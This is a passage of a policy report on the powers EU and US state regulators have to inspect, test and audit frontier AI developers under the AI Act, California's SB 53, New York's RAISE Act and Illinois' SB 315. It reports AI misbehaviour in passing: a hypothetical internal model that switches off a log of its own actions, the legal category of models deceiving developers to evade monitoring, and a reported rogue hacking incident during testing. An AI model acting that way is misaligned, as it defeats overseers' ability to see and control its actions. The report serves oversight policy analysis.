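The duties of model developers are in another part of the Act, whose supervision chapter contains no inspection power. Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* lists articles on monitoring, alerts, requests, evaluations and measures. An official who suspects that a developer has mishandled its systemic-risk assessment can therefore demand documents and test the model, but can't enter the developer's offices to read meeting minutes.

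The office also has little to inspect in December 2026. Most duties on AI systems concern high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and they don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. For now the office can mainly look for prohibited practices and breaches of the transparency rules, such as a chatbot that doesn't tell people it is an AI. From 2 December, the Omnibus also banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. On that day the Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It sent them under the DSA, with which it has more experience.

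### An example: a chat company in California

Suppose a US company sells a chat assistant that runs on its own model. The weights and engineers are in California, and a small sales and legal team works in Dublin. The AI Act applies because the company sells in the EU. Officials suspect the model is better at hacking than the company stated in its model report.

Under Article 92, the Commission would consult the Board and then order the company to open a remote connection to the model, with safeguards and logging turned off. Its experts would run their own hacking tests from Europe and could compare the results with the company's. If the decision included the hosting infrastructure, they could also check that the model they were testing was the one that serves customers. Because nobody would have to travel to California, Article 92 works much better for testing American developers' models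 than an inspection power would. The company's engineers would still have to set up the connection, and the Commission would rely on the threat of a fine to make them do it.

Officials would not learn from the evaluation what the company's managers knew. To find out, they would need emails, test records and minutes. They can demand these through a request for information, but the company's lawyers do the searching.

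Now suppose that the chat assistant also appears to generate sexual images of real people without their consent. Officials could use Article 75a to go to the Dublin office, copy records about the assistant and question the staff there. It is less clear whether they could also open files on Californian servers from a computer in Dublin. The article covers data on any medium, which favours the officials, but the company would surely contest it. During a remote inspection, officials might question the engineers by video, since the article limits where officials can enter premises but not where staff work.

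Officials copying records in Dublin might find an email about an incident that the company never reported. Article 75a allows the office to use what it collects only for the purposes of "this Regulation", which means the whole AI Act, so those purposes arguably include the duties on models. The company would object that officials can't use a product inspection to look for evidence about a model. It would be legally safer for officials to follow up the email with a request for information.

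| What officials want | Article 92 | Article 75a |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model without its safeguards | Yes | Doubtful; orders cover the chat assistant |
| Examine the weights | Yes, if the evaluation needs them | Doubtful |
| Copy records in Dublin | No | Yes, if they concern the assistant |
| Question staff | Only in a voluntary dialogue | Yes, in Dublin; perhaps by video in California |
| Test a model used only inside the company | Disputed | No |
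| Enter the Californian offices or data centre | No | No |

Officials have no legal way to walk through the Californian offices, see how staff use an unreleased model from day to day, or check for themselves whether the company has left files out of its answers. The company could also face a smaller fine for obstructing an inspection than for refusing a model test. Article 75a refers to the lower fines in Article 99(5), so with sales of €20 billion the company would risk up to €200 million for obstruction, a third of the maximum for refusing access to its model.

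US law could be a bigger obstacle than any of this. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration barred Anthropic from providing its Mythos model to foreign nationals, then later lifted the ban, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas quiere forzar a las tecnológicas a seguir sus reglas* (2026). If the US imposed another such ban during an EU evaluation, the company would have to break either US or European law. An EU fine would probably be less serious for the company than the consequences of breaking US law.

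### What the Commission has used so far

As far as is publicly known, the AI Office had opened no evaluation under Article 92 and no inspection under Article 75a by early December 2026. The implementing regulation doesn't require the Commission to announce an evaluation, so a confidential one is possible, but all the Commission's public statements about OpenAI and Anthropic describe requests for information. In November, the policy organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, were still urging EU leaders in an open letter to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk's summary, they also argued that the EU must be able to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what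 the companies declare.

According to a Rapporteur article that Uuk cites, the Commission's latest questions to OpenAI and Anthropic cover reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A written answer can describe the problem, but officials would learn much more by running each company's monitoring on its model and checking what the monitoring misses.

But four months is a short time. Christoph compares the AI Office with the Commission's early enforcement of the DSA, when it opened proceedings against X within months of the main duties taking effect and imposed no fines in the first year. He argues that these early cases still made other platforms take the law more seriously. If the Commission opens its planned cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, it will be moving about as quickly as it did under the DSA. Evaluating one of their models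 would be the more important test of the AI Office, because the DSA cases gave the Commission little practice at testing AI models.

### Test facilities and staff

Until August the Commission could test only what companies chose to offer. OpenAI volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no offer, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic agreed in early June to let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, use Mythos, but a month later the agency still hadn't tested it because the two sides were negotiating the conditions, ABC Color reported. ENISA eventually got access to Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic's selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The deadline in an Article 92 decision should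 prevent delays like this, although only the AI Office can use Article 92, and only for the purposes of the Act.

On 7 July the Commission presented a strategy for secure access to advanced models. It plans to create an EU mechanism for testing them in 2027. With ENISA it will also write criteria for how developers should give access to EU institutions, companies and operators of critical infrastructure, and prepare for cases where a developer restricts or withdraws access. Until the mechanism exists, the AI Office will have to run evaluations on whatever systems its staff and appointed experts can assemble. Testing a stolen-weights scenario or a capable hacking agent requires computers that no one can break into or out of, and the summer's incidents showed that even the leading developers struggle to build them.

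The office's unit for evaluating models is also small, with 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a late-September New York Times report that staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement. The unit's staff also have to read model reports, follow up incidents and analyse the replies to the August letters. A single evaluation with employee-level access could occupy much of the unit for weeks.

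Article 75a lets the office recover the full cost of supervising a company, including staff costs, but only in cases of non-compliance involving AI systems. The office must therefore pay for model evaluations from its ordinary budget. Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff by 2030, which would roughly quadruple the unit, but the office will need many of those people well before then to test models as fast as developers release them.

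## California: summaries and incident reports under SB 53

Under SB 53, developers publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. They also confidentially send Cal OES, the state's emergency management office, summaries of the risks from internal use of their models and reports of critical safety incidents. The statute, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), gives California officials no power to ask for anything further, so its exact wording matters more than that of the EU rules.

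### What developers publish

Only large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, have to write a safety framework. It must explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, uses outside evaluators, secures unreleased weights and handles the risk that a model used internally evades the company's oversight. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

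SB 53 sets no limit on acceptable risk. According to a September 2025 committee analysis for the California Assembly, developers only have to describe whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Once a company has published its framework, though, it must follow it, and the Attorney General can sue if it doesn't. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, because a promise to carry out "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise to run a particular test before every launch.

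A developer must publish its transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Every developer above the computing threshold must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Developers can put all of this in the system card they would probably have published anyway.

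A developer must publish a transparency report even if it releases a model to only a few selected customers. Giving outside testers access doesn't trigger this requirement, nor does any amount of internal use. The framework is therefore the only public document that must cover unreleased models. It describes the company's methods in general, so readers may not learn from it that a particular model exists.

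A company that redacts either document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the full version for five years. The statute doesn't give any official the right to read the full version, which would mainly be useful to the Attorney General, who might obtain it in a lawsuit.

### The confidential summaries

A large developer must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models. The statute doesn't define "summary". It lists what the summaries in transparency reports must cover, including the results, but has no such list for internal-use summaries. A company could arguably comply with one page stating that it had assessed the risk and found it low. The ban on materially misleading statements should apply to a summary that conceals a bad result, but it would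 be much harder to act against an accurate summary with very little detail.

The meaning of "any" is also open to dispute. It suggests that the company must summarise every assessment it carries out, but SB 53 doesn't say how often the company must do one. That depends mostly on the company's own framework. A developer that promises quarterly assessments has to do them every quarter, while one that promises assessments "where warranted" has far more freedom.

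The summaries need only cover catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. An internal model that kept breaking into small companies' servers might never appear in a summary if the developer judged that the damage would stay well below $1 billion.

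Summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can choose "another reasonable schedule" by informing Cal OES in writing, and Cal OES doesn't have to approve it. To challenge an annual schedule, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that it was unreasonable. Even a quarterly summary may be out of date by the time Cal OES receives it if the company retrains its internal model every day, as in Kwon and Casper's example.

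Cal OES may show the summaries only to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries, incident reports and employees' reports are all exempt from California's public-records law. The Legislature reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That concern is sensible, because a summary explaining how a model got past its monitoring could help an attacker.

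But the secrecy also seems to keep the summaries from other parts of government. SB 53 allows Cal OES and the Attorney General to share incident reports and employees' reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies. It has no such provision for summaries of internal use. Cal OES might argue that a lawyer in the Attorney General's office has a "need to know", but the text doesn't settle this, even though only the Attorney General can sue over a summary that breaks the law.

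### Can Cal OES ask for more?

Cal OES cannot demand the assessment behind a summary or make the company answer questions about it. The statute requires the office to set up the reporting channels, protect the submissions, review incident reports and write an annual report. A developer that learns more about an incident after reporting it may file an amended report but doesn't have to. Officials can still ask for more, and a company that wants good relations with the state would probably tell them something, but SB 53 sets no penalty for declining.

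Suppose a developer is using an unreleased model to write training code, and its engineers find that the model has been switching off a log of its own actions. The company publishes no transparency report, because it hasn't deployed the model. It files no incident report if it concludes that the behaviour didn't materially increase catastrophic risk. Its next summary might mention in one sentence that it had found and fixed a monitoring problem. A Cal OES analyst could ask for the logs, and the company could refuse. The AI Office could demand the same logs under Article 91, though the company might dispute that the EU's rules cover an unreleased model.

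Cal OES has a limited power to make regulations, but using it could leave the state with less information. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter incident-reporting rules, and developers may then follow that instead, even if it doesn't require any report to California. No federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents as of September 2026, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), so this is hypothetical for now. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, which could matter for models built for military or intelligence work.

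Attorney General Rob Bonta can go further than Cal OES. He opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). SB 53 contains no subpoena power, so he presumably relied on his office's general authority to investigate companies. In November his office said that OpenAI still hadn't answered detailed questions about the attacks and that the full scope of the problem was therefore unknown. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, however, OpenAI said that it had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to share information. A subpoena is a tool for investigating a suspected violation, and a poor way to keep track of what several companies are doing with their internal models.

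### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Event | What else the law requires |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm resulting from it |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour |

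The first three require someone to have suffered harm, which excludes some events that officials would most want to hear about early. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights, it could run the model without safeguards for years, but probably nobody would be injured on the day of the theft, so the developer wouldn't have to tell Cal OES. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer would have five days to report the theft to the AI Office. The harm requirement also fits badly with the Legislature's finding in SB 53 that prompt reports let the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge.

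The fourth kind requires no harm, and press accounts sometimes leave it out. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), for example, describes the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have materialised. But the developer first judges whether a deception "materially" increased the risk, and Cal OES won't see any cases the developer leaves out. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the definition to cover loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that his office doubted whether it already covered them.

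Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police rather than Cal OES. The statute requires the reporting form to ask for the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. It doesn't require the company to name the model, explain the cause or describe what it has changed since. Under the EU Code, by contrast, a company must update the AI Office every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

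Members of the public can also report incidents. If an AI agent attacked a company's systems, for example, the company could file a report, which would give Cal OES a source of information that the developer doesn't control. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

### Whistleblowers and what legislators removed

SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. Contracts that forbid such disclosures are also unlawful.

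For the people it covers, the protection is fairly strong. An employee only has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway. Employees can ask a court for a quick temporary order, and if they win, the court may make the company pay their lawyers' fees. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and report the disclosures every quarter to their directors, except any director the employee accused.

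SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out many people. An engineer who works on training infrastructure may not be covered, and an outside contractor who tests the model is not. Employees whom SB 53 doesn't cover can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, but it mainly protects people who report violations of the law. Since SB 53 leaves most safety decisions to the company, a practice can be very dangerous without breaking the law.

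An earlier draft of SB 53 protected both employees and contractors, according to *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (Bennett, 2025). By September 2025, the committee's analysis described protection for employees only and explained that the bill had changed to address its opponents' concerns (California Assembly, 2025, read in a copy). This supports the criticism that late amendments narrowed the protection, though the analysis doesn't show which opponent asked for which change.

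Legislators dropped audits in the same period. The July version would have required large developers to undergo annual third-party audits from 2030, according to that month's California Assembly analysis, which already called the bill a "light-touch approach". In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and an emergency shutdown capability. The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025) reports that Meta, Alphabet, OpenAI and the trade group TechNet then lobbied against SB 53 as well, saying they preferred federal rules, while Anthropic supported it. Legislators also strengthened the bill by lowering the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths to more than 50.

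Without an audit, nobody outside the company has to check a framework, a summary or an incident report before the state relies on it.

### Penalties

A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement or doesn't follow its own framework. A false statement isn't punishable if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.005 percent of that revenue. A company that skipped four quarterly summaries might face up to $4 million if a court counted each as a separate violation.

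Smaller developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. The Attorney General might be able to sue a smaller company under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any unlawful business practice.

Bonta sued OpenAI under that law on 16 November 2026 and also claimed public nuisance. He alleges that the company tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He is asking for $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). At that rate, he would need to prove 400 violations to reach $1 million, the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. The press accounts of the lawsuit don't mention SB 53.

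The likely reason is that SB 53 penalizes developers for failing to write required documents, report incidents, tell the truth or follow their own frameworks, but not for careless testing itself. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI install monitoring and secure its test environments, and SB 53 provides only for fines. One of his allegations looks closer to an SB 53 violation. CBS News reports that OpenAI had assured the public that its testing took place under strict controls and constant oversight. If that was false, it might count as a misleading statement about managing catastrophic risk. The Attorney General would then have to show that the risk was catastrophic as the law defines it, which would be a lot of work for a small fine.

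### The first year at Cal OES

Companies and members of the public file reports through an online portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes. The centre coordinates the state's cybersecurity work, so its staff should know how to handle a report of a hacking incident, but assessing a claim about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon requires quite different expertise.

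Cal OES is a large organisation, but AI is a very small part of its work. It responds to disasters, runs public safety communications and distributes grants, including funds for victims of crime. According to a California Senate budget paper, the Governor's budget for 2026–27 gave it 1,914 positions and $3 billion, including $2.2 billion in federal money. The office hasn't said publicly how many of its staff work on SB 53. It has some specialist knowledge, because Michael Chen, an Oxford researcher who worked on a major study of the law, has since joined it.

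The Attorney General announced plans in late 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). These hires may be more useful than extra analysts at Cal OES, because the Attorney General can issue subpoenas and the new staff would know what to ask for.

Cal OES hasn't said how many incident reports or summaries it has received. Its first annual report to the Legislature and the Governor, which the statute requires "beginning January 1, 2027", should give some anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must produce a similar report about disclosures by covered employees. Neither report has to cover the summaries of internal use.

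California has only a few frontier developers, so Cal OES may struggle to describe an incident without identifying the company, and its report may contain little more than totals. Even a total would be useful. Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, so if Cal OES reports three or fewer, legislators will have a rough idea of how much the legal definition leaves out.

### A first step, or too little?

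The most detailed defence of SB 53 is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by policy researchers, with Scott Singer as lead writer. It argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may turn out badly, but that waiting could leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 addresses this by making companies disclose how they manage risks, which gives legislators evidence for better rules later. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law trusts them to design their own practices, and government bodies then check their claims. The report calls the law a "critical first step" and says that California still needs better evaluators and enough information about serious incidents.

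Several contributors have changed jobs since they did this work. Besides Chen, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the writing group is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised the project, is at OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and they don't refute its argument, but they mean that people connected with the project now work for the office that receives the reports and for companies that file them.

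Critics think the law demands too little. Advocates of stricter regulation told CalMatters that the threshold for reportable incidents should be low enough to cover events like the summer's hacks. Newsom's own advisers have since asked for many of the provisions legislators took out in 2025.

The Carnegie argument is persuasive about disclosure. Before 2026 a company could publish a safety framework and ignore it with few legal consequences, and that is no longer true. The argument is much less convincing about verification, because Cal OES can't ask to see an assessment, test a model or send in an auditor. It also depends on evidence reaching legislators. The summaries of internal use are probably the most novel information that SB 53 produces, but the law gives legislators no clear way to see them, even in aggregated form.

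### Proposals to amend the law

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, called for changes to it in August 2026, the month after the Hugging Face attack. On 18 September Newsom signed an executive order that gave state agencies two months to recommend amendments. The agencies were to consider placing independent verifiers in developers' labs, having them check the documents companies file, and widening the definition of reportable incidents. The order also sped up work on two new laws about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405.

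Newsom presented the results on 18 November. The state would set baseline safety standards for AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Several of the recommendations would change what officials can see:

- Companies would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and would have to report more kinds of incident.
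- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.
- Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.
- Licensed verification organisations would get sufficient access to models and give state regulators their unredacted findings.

The first three come from CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, and the last from UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency. The 48-hour deadline would match the EU Code's shortest deadline, which applies only to serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The disclosure about computing power would regularly give California information that the AI Office can get only by tying a question to one of the Act's duties. Outsiders would also have difficulty estimating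 this information, since it depends on how a company divides up its computers.

The verifiers would make the biggest difference, because the state would have a second source to check companies' claims against. Their value would depend on who chooses and pays them. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs keep working with them. The recommendations therefore suggest that California consider assigning auditors to companies itself. It could also revoke the licences of auditors that lack independence or technical expertise.

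The recommendation that attracted the most attention would let officials order an emergency shutdown of a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of it. The order would take effect at once, although the company could ask a court to suspend it, and Cal OES would investigate afterwards. Officials could hardly gather such evidence with their SB 53 powers, so the proposal depends heavily on the verifiers. Without them, the state would rely mainly on the company for information about the model, and the company might be slow to report or fail to recognise the danger.

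None of this is binding until the Legislature acts, and members could introduce bills from 7 December. Newsom raised the possibility of a special session in September, but he is about to leave office, so the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign or veto most of these bills.

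## New York and Illinois: registration and independent audits

Other states have already enacted two of the changes that Newsom's advisers want in California, faster incident reports and outside checks. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois' SB 315 sets the same deadline and adds an annual audit. California enacted two laws about AI auditors in September 2026. None of these measures was in operation in December 2026.

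| Measure | Starts |
|---|---|
| New York: registration, incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois: registration, incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks, whistleblower protection | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois: published safety frameworks and annual audits | 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813: criteria for organisations that verify AI safety | Due by 1 January 2028 |
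| California AB 1405: registry of AI auditors | Due by 1 January 2029 |

### New York's office inside the banking regulator

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She had objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The March 2026 amendments brought the Act close to SB 53 and reduced the information available to the state. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the earlier text required an annual independent audit and gave state officials access to unredacted safety protocols. The final Act contains neither provision.

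The Act creates a new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which also supervises New York's banks and insurers. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that DFS now has authority over large AI developers outside finance. DFS has far more experience supervising powerful companies than Cal OES does, but it too will need different expertise to judge tests of AI models.

Large developers must register. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the codified text of this rule, forbids them to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contact people, and the company must renew it at least every two years. Registered companies share the cost of running the office, which publishes a list of them. The office can fine a company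 $1,000 a day for failing to register or to correct false information. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue above $500 million. The Attorney General might also be able to seek the larger penalties.

The statement doesn't have to list the company's models, but it must contain "all the information required by the office". The office could try to use that phrase to ask how many frontier models a company runs in-house. Companies would probably object that this question goes beyond identifying the developer.

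A company has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, counted from when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. It therefore can't easily gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. But New York copied California's definition of an incident, which doesn't cover thefts of model weights that hurt nobody.

New York improved on California's rules for the confidential summaries of internal-use risks. As in California, the default is one summary every three months, but a company needs the office's agreement to use a different schedule. The office may also pass the summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General, who can sue over them. But the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection of its own, so employees must rely on the state's general law.

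### What New York may demand beyond the filings

The office's most useful power is to make rules. Under the text published by the New York State Senate (2026), it may consider requiring further reports or publications to improve safety and transparency. The Act's examples include providing information after an incident and sending safety frameworks directly to the office. New York could therefore require every developer to explain what caused an incident and what it has changed since, which California's law does not require.

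The power to "consider" requirements probably includes the power to impose them, since the Act also authorises the office to adopt the rules it needs, though a company might argue otherwise. The bigger limitation is that a rule applies to all companies and has to set out in advance what they must report, so it wouldn't help an official who reads a puzzling summary and wants to see the test logs behind it.

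The Act doesn't give the office power to demand particular documents, question staff, test a model or enter premises. The contact people named in the registration are responsible for "receiving inquiries" from the office, but the Act doesn't require the company to answer them.

DFS has wider investigative powers over banks and insurers under other laws. The RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law, so it is unclear whether DFS could use those powers against an AI developer. The Act's duties add to those in other laws, which gives DFS some room to argue that it can. A developer would probably go to court the first time DFS tried.

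### The Illinois audit

In Illinois, incident reports go to both the Attorney General, who can sue, and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. Registration works much as in New York, but companies must renew it every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers.

The company chooses and pays the auditor. Under the Illinois Act, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. The state doesn't approve the choice, and a company may change auditors every year. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares would clearly count, but it is less clear whether a large consulting contract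 would.

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and the ban on false statements. Because a developer must follow its own framework, the auditor must also check whether it did. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor needn't check that the developer reported every one. The auditor also doesn't have to test a model or decide whether its risks are acceptable.

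The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions make sense for documents that would help a thief or a rival, but an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a finding that the company disputes. It is also unclear whether "materials" includes a working copy of the model or only documents about it.

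The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the requirements, the reasons for them, and the company's internal controls. It must also list the audit staff and their conflicts of interest, and explain the methods used. The company has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General.

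The state therefore receives more than a summary but less than the full report. Officials can request access to the report, but the company may still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Act exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests if the state obtains them. The exemption would protect a company that handed them over voluntarily or in a lawsuit, but it doesn't entitle officials to demand them.

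Suppose a developer's framework promises a hacking test of each new model before staff start using it extensively. The auditor compares the test records with the access logs and finds that staff used one model for three weeks before its test. If this deviation is material, the report must list it. The company might redact the model's name and the test results, but the Attorney General would still learn that the company broke its promise and could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. If the framework had promised tests only "where appropriate", the auditor might have found no deviation.

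The audit requirement starts in January 2028, and the Act sets no deadline for auditors to finish, so officials may not receive some of the first reports until 2029.

Federal rules could replace the Illinois requirements only if they include equivalent independent audits. The voluntary accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 probably wouldn't qualify, though it also provides for an outside auditor.

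### California's voluntary verifiers

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Press reports such as CIO Dive's describe them as a framework for independent evaluations and audits, but SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit before it develops, deploys or operates a model, according to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, also called the framework voluntary.

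SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and procedures for suspending them. These organisations would assess the risks of an AI system, which Illinois auditors need not do. An analysis of an earlier version, written for the California Assembly, called the organisations "effectively super-auditors". The assessed company may pay them at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

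Once designated, each organisation must report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its methods, governance and funding. The law doesn't require these reports to include the organisation's findings about any company, so officials might not learn whether a developer passed or failed an assessment.

Developers have some reason to volunteer. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, a court may consider that the company had an audit under a recognised standard, though this doesn't decide the case. An early version of the bill would have given companies immunity from civil claims over AI that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025).

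From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to audit the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They may not audit their own work or assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. Nobody may negotiate for a job with the company while auditing it. Licensed accountants can mostly follow their own professional standards instead, which should make it easier for large accounting firms to enter the field.

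The audit report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to send it to a regulator. The report must state what the auditor couldn't assess and any material gaps in access, which would be very useful to a regulator. The state might see some of the evidence if it investigated an auditor for misconduct, because auditors must keep their documentation for ten years and the agency may obtain the information it reasonably needs.

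California's registry will cover little frontier AI work unless the state makes audits compulsory, as Newsom's November proposals would. It probably won't cover audits required by Illinois, even those done in San Francisco, because the registry law appears to concern compliance with California's own rules.

### Hired auditors and official examiners

Whatever a government examiner reads is available to the regulator, and the examiner can quickly follow up on an odd answer. An auditor works under a contract with the company. In Illinois, most of what the auditor learns will stay between the two, and the Act gives officials no right to question the auditor about it.

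There are still good arguments for using auditors. State offices have few people who can evaluate a frontier model, and hiring more would be expensive. Audits move that cost to the companies. Developers may also be more willing to open their files to a firm bound by a confidentiality agreement than to several government offices, any of which could leak them. And an annual audit happens even if no official suspects a problem, which matters because officials often don't know what to ask for.

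Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audits as a shift from documents developers write about themselves to independent verification. This is true of a company's procedures, but an auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it promised without noticing that the tests were too easy.

The main argument against hired auditors is that a company can replace one it finds too strict. An auditor with few possible clients can't afford to lose many of them. METR's Rif Saurous described this to California's senators as "soft pressure". Financial auditing has had the same problem. Arthur Andersen earned large consulting fees from the energy company Enron while approving its accounts. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Illinois has no such body for AI auditors, and California's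 will mainly respond to complaints.

Auditors and examiners could also work together. If officials could choose the auditor, read the full report and question the people who wrote it, they would get much of what an examiner provides without employing as many specialists. California's proposals include the first two powers. Illinois could add these powers by amending its Act before the first audits begin in 2028.

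Even the redacted Illinois reports should help other states. New York and California require nearly the same safety framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two identical, although New York requires companies to describe their practices "in detail". Illinois frameworks must cover almost the same subjects, so most developers will probably write one framework for all three states. An auditor who finds that a company ignored its framework in Illinois will often have found a violation in California and New York too, and officials there can read about it on the company's website.

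## Voluntary testing by the UK and US institutes

Officials in California, New York and Illinois mostly read what companies and their auditors write. UK AISI and CAISI run their own tests on frontier models, often before release, but they see only what developers agree to show them.

### The agreements

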